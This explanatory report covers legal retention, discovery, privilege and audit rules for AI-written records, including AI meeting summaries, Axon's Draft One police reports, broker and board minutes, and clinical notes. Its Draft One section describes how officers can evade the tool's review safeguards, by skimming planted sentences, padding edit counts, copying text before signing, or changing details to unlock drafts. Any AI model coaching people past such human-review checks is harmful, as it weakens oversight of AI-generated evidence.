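In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material that the other controls, if the demand is proportionate to the case. In the copyright litigation that K&L Gates describes, the court ordered a defendant to produce its AI logs because they could show whether its system had reproduced protected works. It refused to make the New York Times produce its logs, which had little to do with the issues. By this reasoning, a finance director who sues for an invented bonus should be able to obtain the transcript of the relevant board meeting, but probably not transcripts of every meeting that year.

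Material on a supplier's server may also be subject to discovery. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* warns that a customer who keeps rights over the supplier's copies increases its possible discovery obligations. But a customer who gives up those rights might be unable to retrieve a recording that would prove its case.

Releasing a hold can be as risky as forgetting to issue one. Minerva26's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* (2026) describes a fraud case in which the medical-device company Medtronic had put more than 300 people's files on hold but left out some employees who mattered to the case. Those employees' files were on hold only for other cases. When those cases ended, Medtronic's normal two-year limit applied again and the system deleted their older emails. Nobody noticed until lawyers ran broad searches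 in 2021. The same could happen to a meeting transcript relevant to two disputes, so a lawyer should check for other disputes before lifting any hold.

### Sanctions under Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when a party to a federal civil case loses electronic evidence that it should have kept. Grimm (2015) explains that the duty to preserve evidence comes from the common law, not from the rule.

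A federal court in Illinois worked through the rule in *Hollis v. CEVA Logistics U.S., Inc.* (2022). Darren Hollis, a warehouse worker, lost his job after a confrontation with a colleague on 28 November 2018. Three white witnesses blamed Hollis, while the accounts of three African American witnesses, including his own, supported him. Three security cameras covered the area, but the company never checked the video, and its system normally erased footage after 30 to 90 days. Hollis sued for race discrimination. Before considering any remedy, the judge had to answer five questions:

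1. **Was the lost material electronically stored information?** CEVA argued that the cameras might not have recorded anything. The judge found that they had, partly because a supervisor had used the system's footage in another investigation that August.
2. **Did the company have a duty to preserve it?** The duty begins when a lawsuit starts or when a reasonable party would expect one. CEVA said it had no duty until March 2019, when it learned of Hollis's official discrimination charge. The judge pointed to his letter of 5 December 2018, which complained of discrimination and mentioned the video twice.
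3. **Was the material relevant?** The video could have shown which witnesses were right.
4. **Did the company lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?** CEVA had taken no steps at all.
5. **Is a replacement unavailable?** CEVA offered its witness statements instead. The judge replied that the rule is about restoring or replacing the electronic information itself, and the witnesses disagreed anyway.

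If the answer to any of these questions is no, the court cannot impose sanctions under the rule. If all five answers are yes, the remedy depends on harm and intent. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair it, such as letting the jury hear how the evidence disappeared. The party must have intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before the court can presume that the material was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party. In Hollis's case, the judge left intent to the jury. He also ordered that the jury hear findings about the loss of the video, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

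The second question usually matters most for routine deletion. In *Johnson v. Tuskegee University* (2025), the plaintiff wanted a Zoom recording from 2022. The university's system had erased it months before the university learned of his lawsuit, so the court refused sanctions. In *Malhotra v. CVS Health Corporation*, decided the same month, Teams messages had disappeared at least two months before the duty to preserve them arose, and the court also refused sanctions. Favro, who reports both cases, notes that neither involved AI transcripts but thinks the same reasoning applies to such transcripts.

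For the committee whose audio is deleted after 30 days, the legal position therefore depends on when a dispute begins. If a lawyer's letter arrives on day 20 and the system still deletes the audio on day 30, a judge will probably find that the committee failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the letter arrives on day 45, the committee had no duty to keep the file when the system deleted it, unless the committee already had reason to expect a claim. It should still ask the supplier whether the file can be recovered.

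An AI transcript is unlikely to replace lost audio if the dispute is about whether the transcript is accurate. Partial replacement may not be enough either. Medtronic recovered 124,026 of one executive's roughly 189,000 lost emails from other employees' mailboxes, but the court still treated the loss as irreversible. It found that Medtronic had planned its move to a new email system reasonably, yet had added nine people to the legal hold too late. The court did not find that Medtronic had meant to hide anything, so the company avoided the harshest sanctions. Medtronic still had to pay legal fees and let the other side raise the loss with the jury.

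Courts sometimes impose the harshest penalty, dismissal. Berman reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's case against the Chicago Transit Authority. The plaintiff and his lawyer also faced nearly $150,000 in sanctions, about half under Rule 37(e).

Breaking a retention schedule does not automatically lead to sanctions, but it can help prove intent. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* explains that a judge may infer intent when a party knew of a separate legal duty to keep the material and normally obeyed it. For example, a judge might infer intent if a council with such a duty always kept audio until it confirmed the minutes, except for the meeting now in dispute.

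### Privilege

Some relevant material is protected from discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material prepared for litigation. Disclosing privileged advice to an outsider can end the protection for that advice and sometimes also for other communications on the same subject. An opponent might therefore argue that a company gave up its privilege by letting the supplier of an AI notetaker process a conversation with its lawyers.

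According to Cahill, no court had directly decided this by June 2026, and rulings on chatbots differ. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge held that a defendant's conversations with the public version of Claude were not protected, even though he later shared them with his lawyer. The app's terms had disclosed that conversations might be used for training and shared with third parties, so he could not expect privacy. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge refused to make a self-represented woman hand over her ChatGPT transcripts. A Colorado judge also protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI-assisted preparation, and held that using an outside AI service does not by itself waive work-product protection.

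The law firm Coopers, in *Move Fast and Break Evidence*, argues that an AI tool on a confidential call between lawyer and client is only a scribe, like the secretaries and interpreters who have long attended such meetings without loss of privilege. The comparison is weaker if the supplier uses the conversation for its own purposes. In litigation against Otter.ai, a court held that the company was a third-party eavesdropper under wiretapping law because it independently collected, kept and used what customers said. The ruling, reported by Clifford Chance, concerned consent to recording, but lawyers challenging privilege are likely to cite it. A company would have a much stronger answer to that challenge if its supplier could not read the transcripts or train on them.

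Coopers accepts that a call with an outside witness is different, because the witness is not seeking legal advice. Until courts settle the matter, the safest course is to stop the notetaker before legal advice begins and have a lawyer write the note. Otherwise, the software may mix privileged advice with ordinary business in one summary, and someone will have to separate them later. A privileged transcript is still subject to a legal hold, because privilege limits who can see a document but does not allow anyone to delete it.

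### Requests from the public and from people in the record

Public bodies may have to release drafts that a private company could keep to itself. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Meeting Recordings Need to Be Kept?* (2024) explains that recordings of the state's government meetings are public records, and that how long an agency keeps them depends on their function and content. If someone requests a record that is due for destruction, the state's Public Records Act forbids the agency to destroy it until the request is resolved. A resident who asks for the audio on day 29 can stop a deletion planned for day 30, if the clerk reads the request in time. In Britain, section 77 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes it a crime to destroy requested information to prevent its release.

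Officials also use AI to search for records that people have requested. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that decides to save the prompts in each case file because it may later have to show a court how it searched.

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people can also ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them this right and lets them add a statement to an incomplete record. If an AI summary wrongly reports that a mother admitted missing her child's medical appointments, she can ask the council to correct it, and the council normally has a month to respond. It should add a dated correction and limit access to the false version, because silently replacing the text would hide what earlier readers relied on. But if a neighbour really did accuse her at the meeting, the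 right doesn't cover the record of that accusation, which is accurate even if the neighbour was mistaken.

Article 18 may be more useful to her. She can ask the council to restrict use of the data while it checks a disputed passage. She can also ask it to keep data it no longer needs, possibly including the audio of her own words, if she needs that data for a legal claim. But she has to ask before the tool deletes the file, and if it does so after 30 days, she may not have seen the summary by then.

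## Keeping the first draft and an audit trail: police reports

Most retention schedules allow staff to delete a draft once the final version exists. California has made an exception for AI-drafted police reports, because a false sentence in one can put someone in jail. A judge deciding whether the police had good reason for an arrest may have little more than the officer's written account, and lawyers often negotiate a plea from the same document. The judge and lawyers may need to know which parts of it, if any, were written by software.

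### From body camera to narrative

Draft One is the most popular product of this kind. Its maker, Axon, is also the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports. Other companies sell similar tools. ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) says a small but growing number of Michigan police departments use such tools.

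Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, explains how the software drafts a report. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and ASR software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. They choose one or more recordings, enter the incident type, the level of any charge and whether they made an arrest, and pick a length, such as 300 to 500 words. Draft One then suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate additions. A language model combines everything into a narrative, normally in the first person. Westword, a Denver newspaper, identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

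Draft One uses only the camera's audio, not its video. If a driver sways but nobody mentions it, the draft will leave it out, and the officer will have to add it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see. It also advises them to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. Repeating helps the speech recogniser, but the clearest words in the transcript may then be the officer's version of what someone said. Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the draft contains a bracketed "INSERT" placeholder for the officer to replace.

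In Heber City, Utah, an AI-generated police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), a sergeant explained that the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Nott's *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public* identifies the tool as Draft One. If the sergeant is right, the speech recogniser may have transcribed the film correctly, and the mistake was to treat its dialogue as part of the incident. The sergeant also said that the software saved him six to eight hours a week.

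Prosecutors in King County, Washington, found an error that was much easier to miss than the frog. Draft One had placed an officer at a crime scene when the officer was not there, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*.

### What the safeguards prove

Departments can set Draft One to insert absurd sentences into a draft, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Officers cannot copy or submit the text until they have removed these sentences. A quick skim is enough to find them, so removing them doesn't show that the officer checked a street name or listened to the recording. The software also blocks only the errors it planted, so a real error, even an absurd one, would not stop the report. A better test would plant plausible errors, such as a changed house number, count how many the officer found, and then remove the rest.

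With another setting, a department can require or only recommend that officers change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, as does replacing a placeholder with new text, but removing planted errors does not.

Suppose a draft has 400 words and the minimum is 10 per cent, or about 40 words. An officer could meet it by filling five placeholders with eight words each and changing nothing else. Correcting "he did threaten me" to "he did not threaten me" adds one word, or 0.25 per cent. The setting therefore measures how much an officer edits, not whether the result is accurate. An officer with a good draft may have to make pointless changes.

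Before copying or submitting the narrative, the officer types their name under an acknowledgement. In the default text, the officer states that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. This proves who accepted responsibility, but not that the officer played the footage, which the default text doesn't mention. Reading a fluent draft may also influence what the officer remembers, much as it can influence what a court reporter hears.

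Officers can avoid the acknowledgement for up to half of a draft by copying the text, 250 characters at a time, before Draft One asks for a signature. EFF also reports that Axon's engineers found a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

Some users cannot check the footage. By default, a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the recordings. An administrator has to grant that permission separately.

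### Why the drafts disappeared

An EFF investigation published in July 2025, based on police records and Axon's manuals, found that Draft One did not store the first draft or any later version. Once an officer pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window, the draft was gone, and nobody could tell which sentences the software had written and which the officer had.

EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. A report might record this as agreement or even a confession. Without the first draft, a reader cannot tell whether the software or the officer made that interpretation. An officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the software, and an honest officer who left in a software error could not prove that the software made it.

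Axon's product manager had explained the design at a recorded discussion, saying that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report is written partly by a company's software and partly by an officer. EFF opposes the product, but its reply is persuasive, because an officer can usually explain their own earlier wording in court, whereas nobody can question a language model about why it chose a phrase.

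The logs at the time showed when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but not what the draft contained. Departments often could not list their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the words "Draft One", which appeared in a disclosure in each report. Police in Frederick, Colorado, lost this ability when they turned off the automatic disclosure, according to a companion EFF report. Axon kept its own record of which reports used the product, and exported the data for Frederick when a journalist asked for the reports.

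### What California requires

Three months after the investigation, California's governor signed Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its requirements are in California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which applies to state and local police but not to federal agents. The California Public Defenders Association supported the bill so that everyone in a case could know who wrote the police report, according to *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín.

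Each agency must have a policy requiring AI-assisted reports to name every AI program used and to state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's staff newsletter *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes the law as requiring this statement on each page, but the enacted statute also allows it within the body of the report.

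The officer who prepared the report must sign it, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". This goes further than Axon's default acknowledgement, which refers only to the officer's belief and recollection. A Californian department should therefore replace the default text.

The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, meaning the final signed version. A first draft is "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency does not have to keep later drafts. A lawyer can therefore compare the first draft with the signed report, but may not be able to see the order in which changes were made between them.

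An AI-assisted draft does not count as the officer's statement unless it is the official report. If the software writes that a suspect ran and the officer changes this to "walked", the officer has not given two conflicting accounts. However, the section does not make the draft confidential, and a defence lawyer could still want it as evidence that the software made a mistake.

For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the report. The section does not require the agency to keep those recordings, so the audit trail may identify a file that no longer exists after the recording's own retention period ends.

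The supplier cannot sell or share the agency's information, or use it for purposes other than the agency's own, except under a court order. But it may access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system.

The section's definition of AI covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or improves an officer's dictated report, so it may not cover the use of a general chatbot to write a report from a few typed facts. The section also sets no penalty for losing a first draft and does not tell courts to exclude a report whose first draft is lost.

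### How long Axon's software keeps the first draft

When the law passed, EFF noted that departments would have to find their own way to save drafts unless Axon changed its product. Axon did change it, and its guide describes a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that saves the AI-generated text before the officer inserts it into the report and begins editing. Draft One still does not save the edited versions. The saved copy also leaves out deliberate errors, headers and footers, because the software adds those later.

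The feature is off by default. Axon says departments should update their policies and retention schedules before turning it on. But roughly three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. A small department may not realise that the default does not comply with Californian law.

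A second setting, "Apply evidence retention policy", deletes a saved draft when the system deletes the recordings used to make it. If a draft came from several recordings, the system keeps it until the last recording is deleted. If the setting is off, the system keeps drafts indefinitely.

Suppose a Californian police department keeps footage of traffic stops for two years and reports for seven (both periods are invented). On 10 March 2026, an officer stops a driver. While she is explaining that she would like to search his car, he says "yeah". The first draft of her report reads "The driver agreed to a search". She leaves that sentence in, pastes the report into another company's records system and signs it that day. The search leads to a conviction. In 2029, after the officer admits lying in a different case, the driver challenges his conviction and says his "yeah" meant only that he was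 listening.

| Date | Event | Draft retention off | On, with deletion tied to footage | On, without that tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 | Officer signs the report | Draft lost when she closes the browser tab | Draft saved | Draft saved |
| 10 March 2028 | System deletes the footage | Lost | Draft deleted too | Still saved |
| 3 September 2029 | Driver challenges the conviction | Lost | Deleted | Still saved |
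| 10 March 2033 | Report expires | Lost | Deleted | Still saved |

California requires the department to keep the draft until 10 March 2033. The department turned on the feature meant to preserve the draft, but with deletion tied to the footage, the draft is deleted five years too early. Axon warns departments in its guide not to use this setting if they keep reports longer than evidence.

If the department had left the setting off, the driver's lawyer could show that the sentence about consent was already in the AI's draft. But without the footage, nobody could hear whether the "yeah" answered a question. To settle such disputes, a department would also have to keep the recording, which section 13663 does not require.

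One setting deletes the draft with the footage and the other keeps it indefinitely, so neither ties the draft to how long the report itself is kept. The rules also differ if the department writes its reports in Axon's own software. Axon Records deletes drafts when a court orders a report expunged. It also deletes the whole draft if staff redact the narrative while partly sealing an incident, so Axon advises them to download a copy first. Axon Standards keeps drafts indefinitely.

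### What a fuller audit trail would record

The logs have improved since EFF's investigation and now include the incident type, the charge level and whether the officer made an arrest. Draft One does not work for felonies or arrests by default, and a supervisor can use the logs to see whether an officer was blocked and then changed these details to get a draft. The guide also lists new entries for when someone downloads or deletes a saved draft or changes the retention settings. The table compares what a lawyer or supervisor might later want to know with what California requires and what Axon stores.

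| Question | Does California require a record? | Does Axon store one? |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Which recordings did it use? | Yes | Yes, by ID number |
| What did it write first? | Yes | Only if the department turns retention on |
| What did the officer type or dictate before the draft? | No | No, only whether they added anything |
| Which edits did the officer make, and when? | No | No, though a reader can compare the first draft with the report |
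| Did the officer check the footage? | No | Partly: user logs show access to a file, not what the officer checked |

Draft One works the officer's additions into the first draft. If the draft says that a driver smelled of alcohol but the transcript never mentions alcohol, the officer may have typed that detail or the language model may have invented it. A saved first draft alone cannot show which, so the system would also have to keep the officer's notes and the transcript as it stood when the model used it.

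In a federal case in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis used a footnote to criticise immigration agents for writing use-of-force reports with ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). In at least one body-camera video, an agent gave the chatbot a brief sentence and several images, then asked it for a narrative. Ellis wrote that this practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She could see how little information the chatbot had received because the agent's camera was on. An audit trail should record these inputs whether or not a camera is running.

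First drafts could also help researchers measure the tools' accuracy. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) argues that without outside testing nobody can know how consistently the tools produce accurate reports. Recent trials provide only partial evidence. Police in Lafayette spent seven months testing Form One, an Axon product that fills in the boxes on a report. According to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, Form One got names and number plates wrong even when people stated them clearly. One officer complained that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access, so the finished product may do better.

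In Manchester, New Hampshire, the criminologist Ian Adams studied Draft One by comparing when officers started and filed their reports. Techdirt describes the department's experience as roughly the same as Lafayette's. The timestamps measure speed, but not how many errors officers corrected, missed or added.

### Disclosure rules and refusals

Utah passed its law, SB 180, before California acted. According to EFF, it requires a disclaimer on any police report that contains AI-generated text, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California went further by requiring agencies to keep the first draft. In Utah, a defence lawyer who sees the disclaimer can ask how AI was used, but the department may have no draft to hand over.

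In September 2024 King County's prosecutors became the first in the country to announce publicly that they would not accept AI-assisted police narratives, according to Fair and Just Prosecution. Their memo, which GeekWire published, allows for reconsideration if the technology improves. Refusing these narratives is simpler than keeping an audit trail and avoids disputes over who wrote which parts. But it works only if officers admit to using AI, since prosecutors cannot reliably recognise AI text pasted into a report. The main benefit of the refusal may be that it makes departments reluctant to buy the tools.

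A recent Arizona case shows how disclosing AI use without a draft can cause trouble for prosecutors. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) says that a state trooper arrested a man for drink-driving on 29 October 2026 after allegedly seeing him drive at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper's report listed the smell of alcohol, open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication, and ended with a note that he had used an AI tool called Truleo. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, could not tell whether AI had written some or all of the allegations, so he could not find probable cause, the reasonable basis that an arrest requires. He released the man but left open the possibility of prosecuting him later.

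The state police require troopers to check each draft against body-camera footage, and a supervisor then reviews the report. This rule is stricter than Axon's default acknowledgement, but a written policy does not prove that the trooper followed it that night. The first draft, the trooper's inputs and a log of access to the video would have given Fenzel much better evidence.

Fenzel took a milder approach to a Draft One report from the town of Gilbert about a domestic disturbance on 12 November. He rejected a felony charge mainly because the report did not show that the alleged victim had reason to fear immediate injury. He found probable cause for two lesser charges but wrote that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he had little information about the AI's contribution, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). One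 commissioner made both decisions early in the case, so other courts may not follow them.

The county's prosecutors have responded with new wording for disclosures, in an email that a local television station obtained (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). The proposed text states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation. This may not satisfy Fenzel, because the trooper's note had already stated that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account" (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). For Draft One users, the proposed wording would often be untrue, because the software itself selects facts from a transcript and writes the first account of them.

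## Record and audit duties in finance and health care

A securities examiner, a financial auditor or a health insurer checking a bill can ask for a firm's notes before anyone has complained about them. They mostly use the notes to check something other than the meeting itself, such as whether a broker's advice suited the client or whether a company has left a debt out of its accounts. An invented sentence in the notes can mislead them even when everyone at the meeting agrees about what happened.

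### When a client summary is a record

Two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules cover most notes of client calls. Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, and Rule 204-2 applies to investment advisers, who charge for advice. Neither rule mentions AI. According to the law firm Duane Morris's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (July 2026), neither the SEC nor FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had decided whether an AI prompt or its output is a record. FINRA's lawyers have asked the SEC about this, according to *FINRA Updates* by Smarsh, a company that sells archiving software.

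Under Rule 17a-4(b)(4), in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a broker-dealer must keep communications "relating to its business as such" for at least three years. These include memoranda between its offices. If a broker emails an AI summary of an investment discussion to the client or a colleague, the firm should therefore keep it. Under a different paragraph, the firm must keep minute books for as long as it exists.

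The difficult case is a summary that stays in the notetaker and is never sent to anyone. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, present both sides of a similar question about chatbots. A prompt may be only a command, like an instruction to a spreadsheet, and so not a communication. But it also goes to an outside company whose staff may read it, and an examiner would learn a lot from it. The spreadsheet comparison is weaker for meeting summaries, because a summary reports a conversation with a client and looks much like a memorandum to the file. Firms also cannot count on arguing that the phrase "business as such" is too vague. Diamond and Sheridan cite a February 2026 case in which a firm made that argument about its text messages and lost.

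The telephone call itself is usually exempt from retention rules. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, told the SEC in October 2025 in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker Dealers* that the rules intentionally left out oral communications. An AI notetaker can therefore turn a conversation the firm had no duty to record into a document it must keep for years.

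Some law firms are more definite about investment advisers. Baker Donelson's *RIAs Should Proceed With Caution When Using AI Tools on Calls* treats AI transcripts and summaries of client calls as records under Rule 204-2. Cooley reaches the same conclusion, citing a legal definition of "record" that includes "transcribed information of any type". Stark & Stark's *AI Transcripts and Investment Advisers* says only that several parts of the rule may apply.

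The cautious reading fits the text better. Rule 204-2, reproduced in eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, requires advisers to keep "the following" records. Those listed include written communications sent or received about recommendations and advice, which advisers must keep for at least five years from the end of the financial year of the last entry. The list has no general category for unsent notes. The broad definition still matters because the Advisers Act lets SEC staff examine all of an adviser's records, and the Securities Exchange Act does the same for broker-dealers. A firm may therefore have to hand over a summary that it kept without being required to.

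The SEC may narrow these duties. Starting in 2022, it and FINRA imposed over $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that failed to preserve business messages, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The SEC has since put "deregulatory" changes to both rules on its agenda, and ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) gave October as the date for the proposals. Two trade bodies support revising the advisers' rule, partly because AI produces so much more data, according to their letter quoted in Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026). The existing rules still apply until the SEC adopts any changes.

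### What FINRA expects of firms that use AI

Summarising and extracting information is the most common use of generative AI among FINRA's member firms, according to *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. FINRA suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people review the output. It has not made these suggestions rules for AI summaries, but its existing rules on supervision, communications and recordkeeping apply whatever technology a firm uses.

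FINRA published its report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA's report focuses more on AI agents, which carry out several steps with little human involvement and can compound an invented fact from one step to the next. It suggests that firms keep detailed logs of what agents do and give them no access to systems that change accounts. This is relevant to notetakers that also update client files, because the software may write a summary and copy a line of it into a client's profile without anyone having read that line.

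### Unalterable storage and the audit-trail option

Rule 17a-4 gives broker-dealers two ways to store electronic records. The older way is a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, often called WORM, for "write once, read many". If a broker corrects a summary stored this way, the system saves the correction as a new file and leaves the original unchanged.

The alternative is an audit trail, which the SEC (2022) added when it amended the rule. The firm can keep its records in an ordinary database, where staff can edit them. The system must log every change and deletion, with the date and time and, "if applicable", the identity of the person who made it. It must also keep enough information to re-create the original. If someone changes "moderate" to "aggressive", an examiner should be able to see both words, the time of the change and the employee's name. The words "if applicable" leave a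 gap when software makes the change, so a careful firm would log the tool's name and version.

Under either option, the firm must be able to produce a record immediately when an examiner asks for it. A firm that uses an audit trail must also supply the history in a form people can read. Rule 204-2 is less strict, since advisers need procedures that reasonably protect electronic records from loss and alteration, but the rule does not require unalterable storage or a log of every edit.

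Neither system can show that a summary was accurate when it arrived, and neither captures edits that a broker makes in the notetaker before exporting the text. If the firm stores only the exported version, its audit trail may begin after the most important change.

### A risk tolerance that nobody stated

Suppose Ms Hale, a retired teacher, opens a brokerage account in January 2026 and describes her risk tolerance as moderate. On 3 March she calls her broker to ask what an "aggressive" portfolio is, and he explains. The AI summary of the call reads "Client confirmed an aggressive risk tolerance", and the broker copies this into her profile. A week later he recommends a fund of small-company shares, and she invests $150,000.

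In May 2027 an examiner tests a sample of the firm's recommendations. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given her investment profile. That profile includes her risk tolerance. Such reviews are among the SEC's priorities for 2027, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. On the current profile alone, the fund looks suitable, so the outcome depends on what else the examiner asks for:

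| Evidence | What it shows | Must the firm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account form, January 2026 | Moderate tolerance | Yes, for at least six years |
| Profile after the call | Aggressive tolerance | Yes, for at least six years |
| AI summary | She "confirmed" an aggressive tolerance | Probably |
| History of the profile | The broker changed it on 3 March | Yes, as an edit log or as two stored versions |
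| Recording of the call | She asked about the word and never chose it | Usually not |

The rule on communications might not have covered the summary if it had stayed in the notetaker, but the broker used it to update the customer's profile. Rule 17a-3, the companion rule on which records a firm must create, covers information collected from retail customers for Regulation Best Interest (FINRA, *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations*, 2026). The firm would struggle to argue that the summary was a private working note when it was the only source for the customer's new risk tolerance.

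If the recording survives, it proves the case against the firm. The broker was on the call and could have noticed that the summary was wrong, even if he believed it. If the recording is gone, the examiner has two conflicting profiles, a summary that supports the second, and whatever Ms Hale remembers 14 months later. The summary is then poor evidence for the firm, because a cautious retired customer rarely becomes an aggressive investor in two months without giving a reason, and the summary doesn't contain one.

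The firm could have prevented all this by emailing Ms Hale on 3 March: "I have changed your risk tolerance from moderate to aggressive. Is that right?" Her reply would have been a record that came from her. Rule 17a-3 requires firms to send customers an updated account record when their investment objectives change, but a change in risk tolerance alone may not trigger that duty.

### Board minutes in a company audit

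Financial auditors read board minutes to find matters that should appear in the accounts, such as loans, lawsuits, dividends and dealings with directors. They also read the minutes of meetings after the year-end, because a later event may change the figures or require a note. Under AS 2801, a standard for audits of American public companies, auditors must read the available minutes and ask about any meeting that has none. The international standard on later events, ISA 560, has a similar requirement. American auditors also obtain a letter in which management confirms it has supplied all the minutes.

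Minutes come from inside the company, so they are weaker evidence than, for example, a letter a bank sends directly to the auditor. AS 1105, the American standard on audit evidence, adds that internal information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. The international standard, ISA 500, treats documents as more reliable than oral evidence. For example, it ranks a record written at the time of a meeting above a later spoken account.

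An AI summary is written at the time of the meeting, but a language model, unlike a secretary, did not witness it. The auditor therefore learns more from the company's controls, such as who compared the draft with the recording and whether the board approved it, than from the summary itself. Auditors are also more likely to read an unchecked draft, because AI may produce one within an hour of the meeting. Minutes of the most recent meetings used to be unavailable for weeks, so auditors had to ask people what had happened.

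Suppose an American company's directors discuss a $2 million dividend on 18 December and agree to return to it in January, but the AI-written minutes wrongly record that the board declared it. Once a board declares a dividend, the company normally owes the money to its shareholders, so the auditor expects to see a $2 million debt in the accounts at 31 December. If the accounts show none, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the inconsistency. Checking the secretary's notes, the recording or the January minutes will probably reveal the error, but it takes some extra work. The auditor may also trust the company's other minutes less.

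The error is more dangerous if the finance department has recorded the debt from the same minutes. The accounts then match the minutes only because they were based on them, and an auditor who compares the two will find nothing wrong. Other evidence, such as the absence of any payment or announcement to shareholders, could still expose the mistake. An invented approval can also hide real misconduct. If a director borrowed company money without permission, a false sentence approving the loan would satisfy an auditor checking for authorisation.

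A missing resolution is harder to discover. If the board agreed to guarantee a subsidiary's $5 million bank loan and the summary left this out, the auditor would find nothing about the guarantee in the minutes, but might still learn of it from the bank or the loan contract. Comparing the agenda and board papers with the minutes is an easy extra check, since an auditor who found a paper on the guarantee but no recorded decision would ask what the board decided. If auditors cannot get enough evidence about an amount large enough to matter, they have to qualify their opinion on the accounts or decline to give one.

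### Error rates in clinical notes

The best measurements of error come from medical notes. Fox and colleagues' 2026 study of three commercial products, described earlier, found at least one error in 31.3 per cent of notes by its strict standard. Asgari and colleagues (2025) counted sentences instead, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written from transcripts, and found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent. They judged that the models had wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45 per cent. They rated 44 per cent of the hallucinations but only 17 per cent of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

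As with clips and whole meetings, the two rates differ mostly because one is per sentence and the other is per note. If a note has 25 sentences and each independently has a 1.47 per cent chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in the note is about 31 per cent (1 − 0.9853²⁵). The close match with Fox and colleagues' figure is partly luck, since they also counted other kinds of error. Asgari's figures are averages over 18 versions of a system, including experimental ones, and several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells a note-writing tool. Changing the instructions reduced the number of major errors.

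Both studies measured errors in drafts, so they do not show how many remain after a doctor reads and signs the note, which is the figure that matters most for patients and insurers.

### The signature, the log and the right to amend

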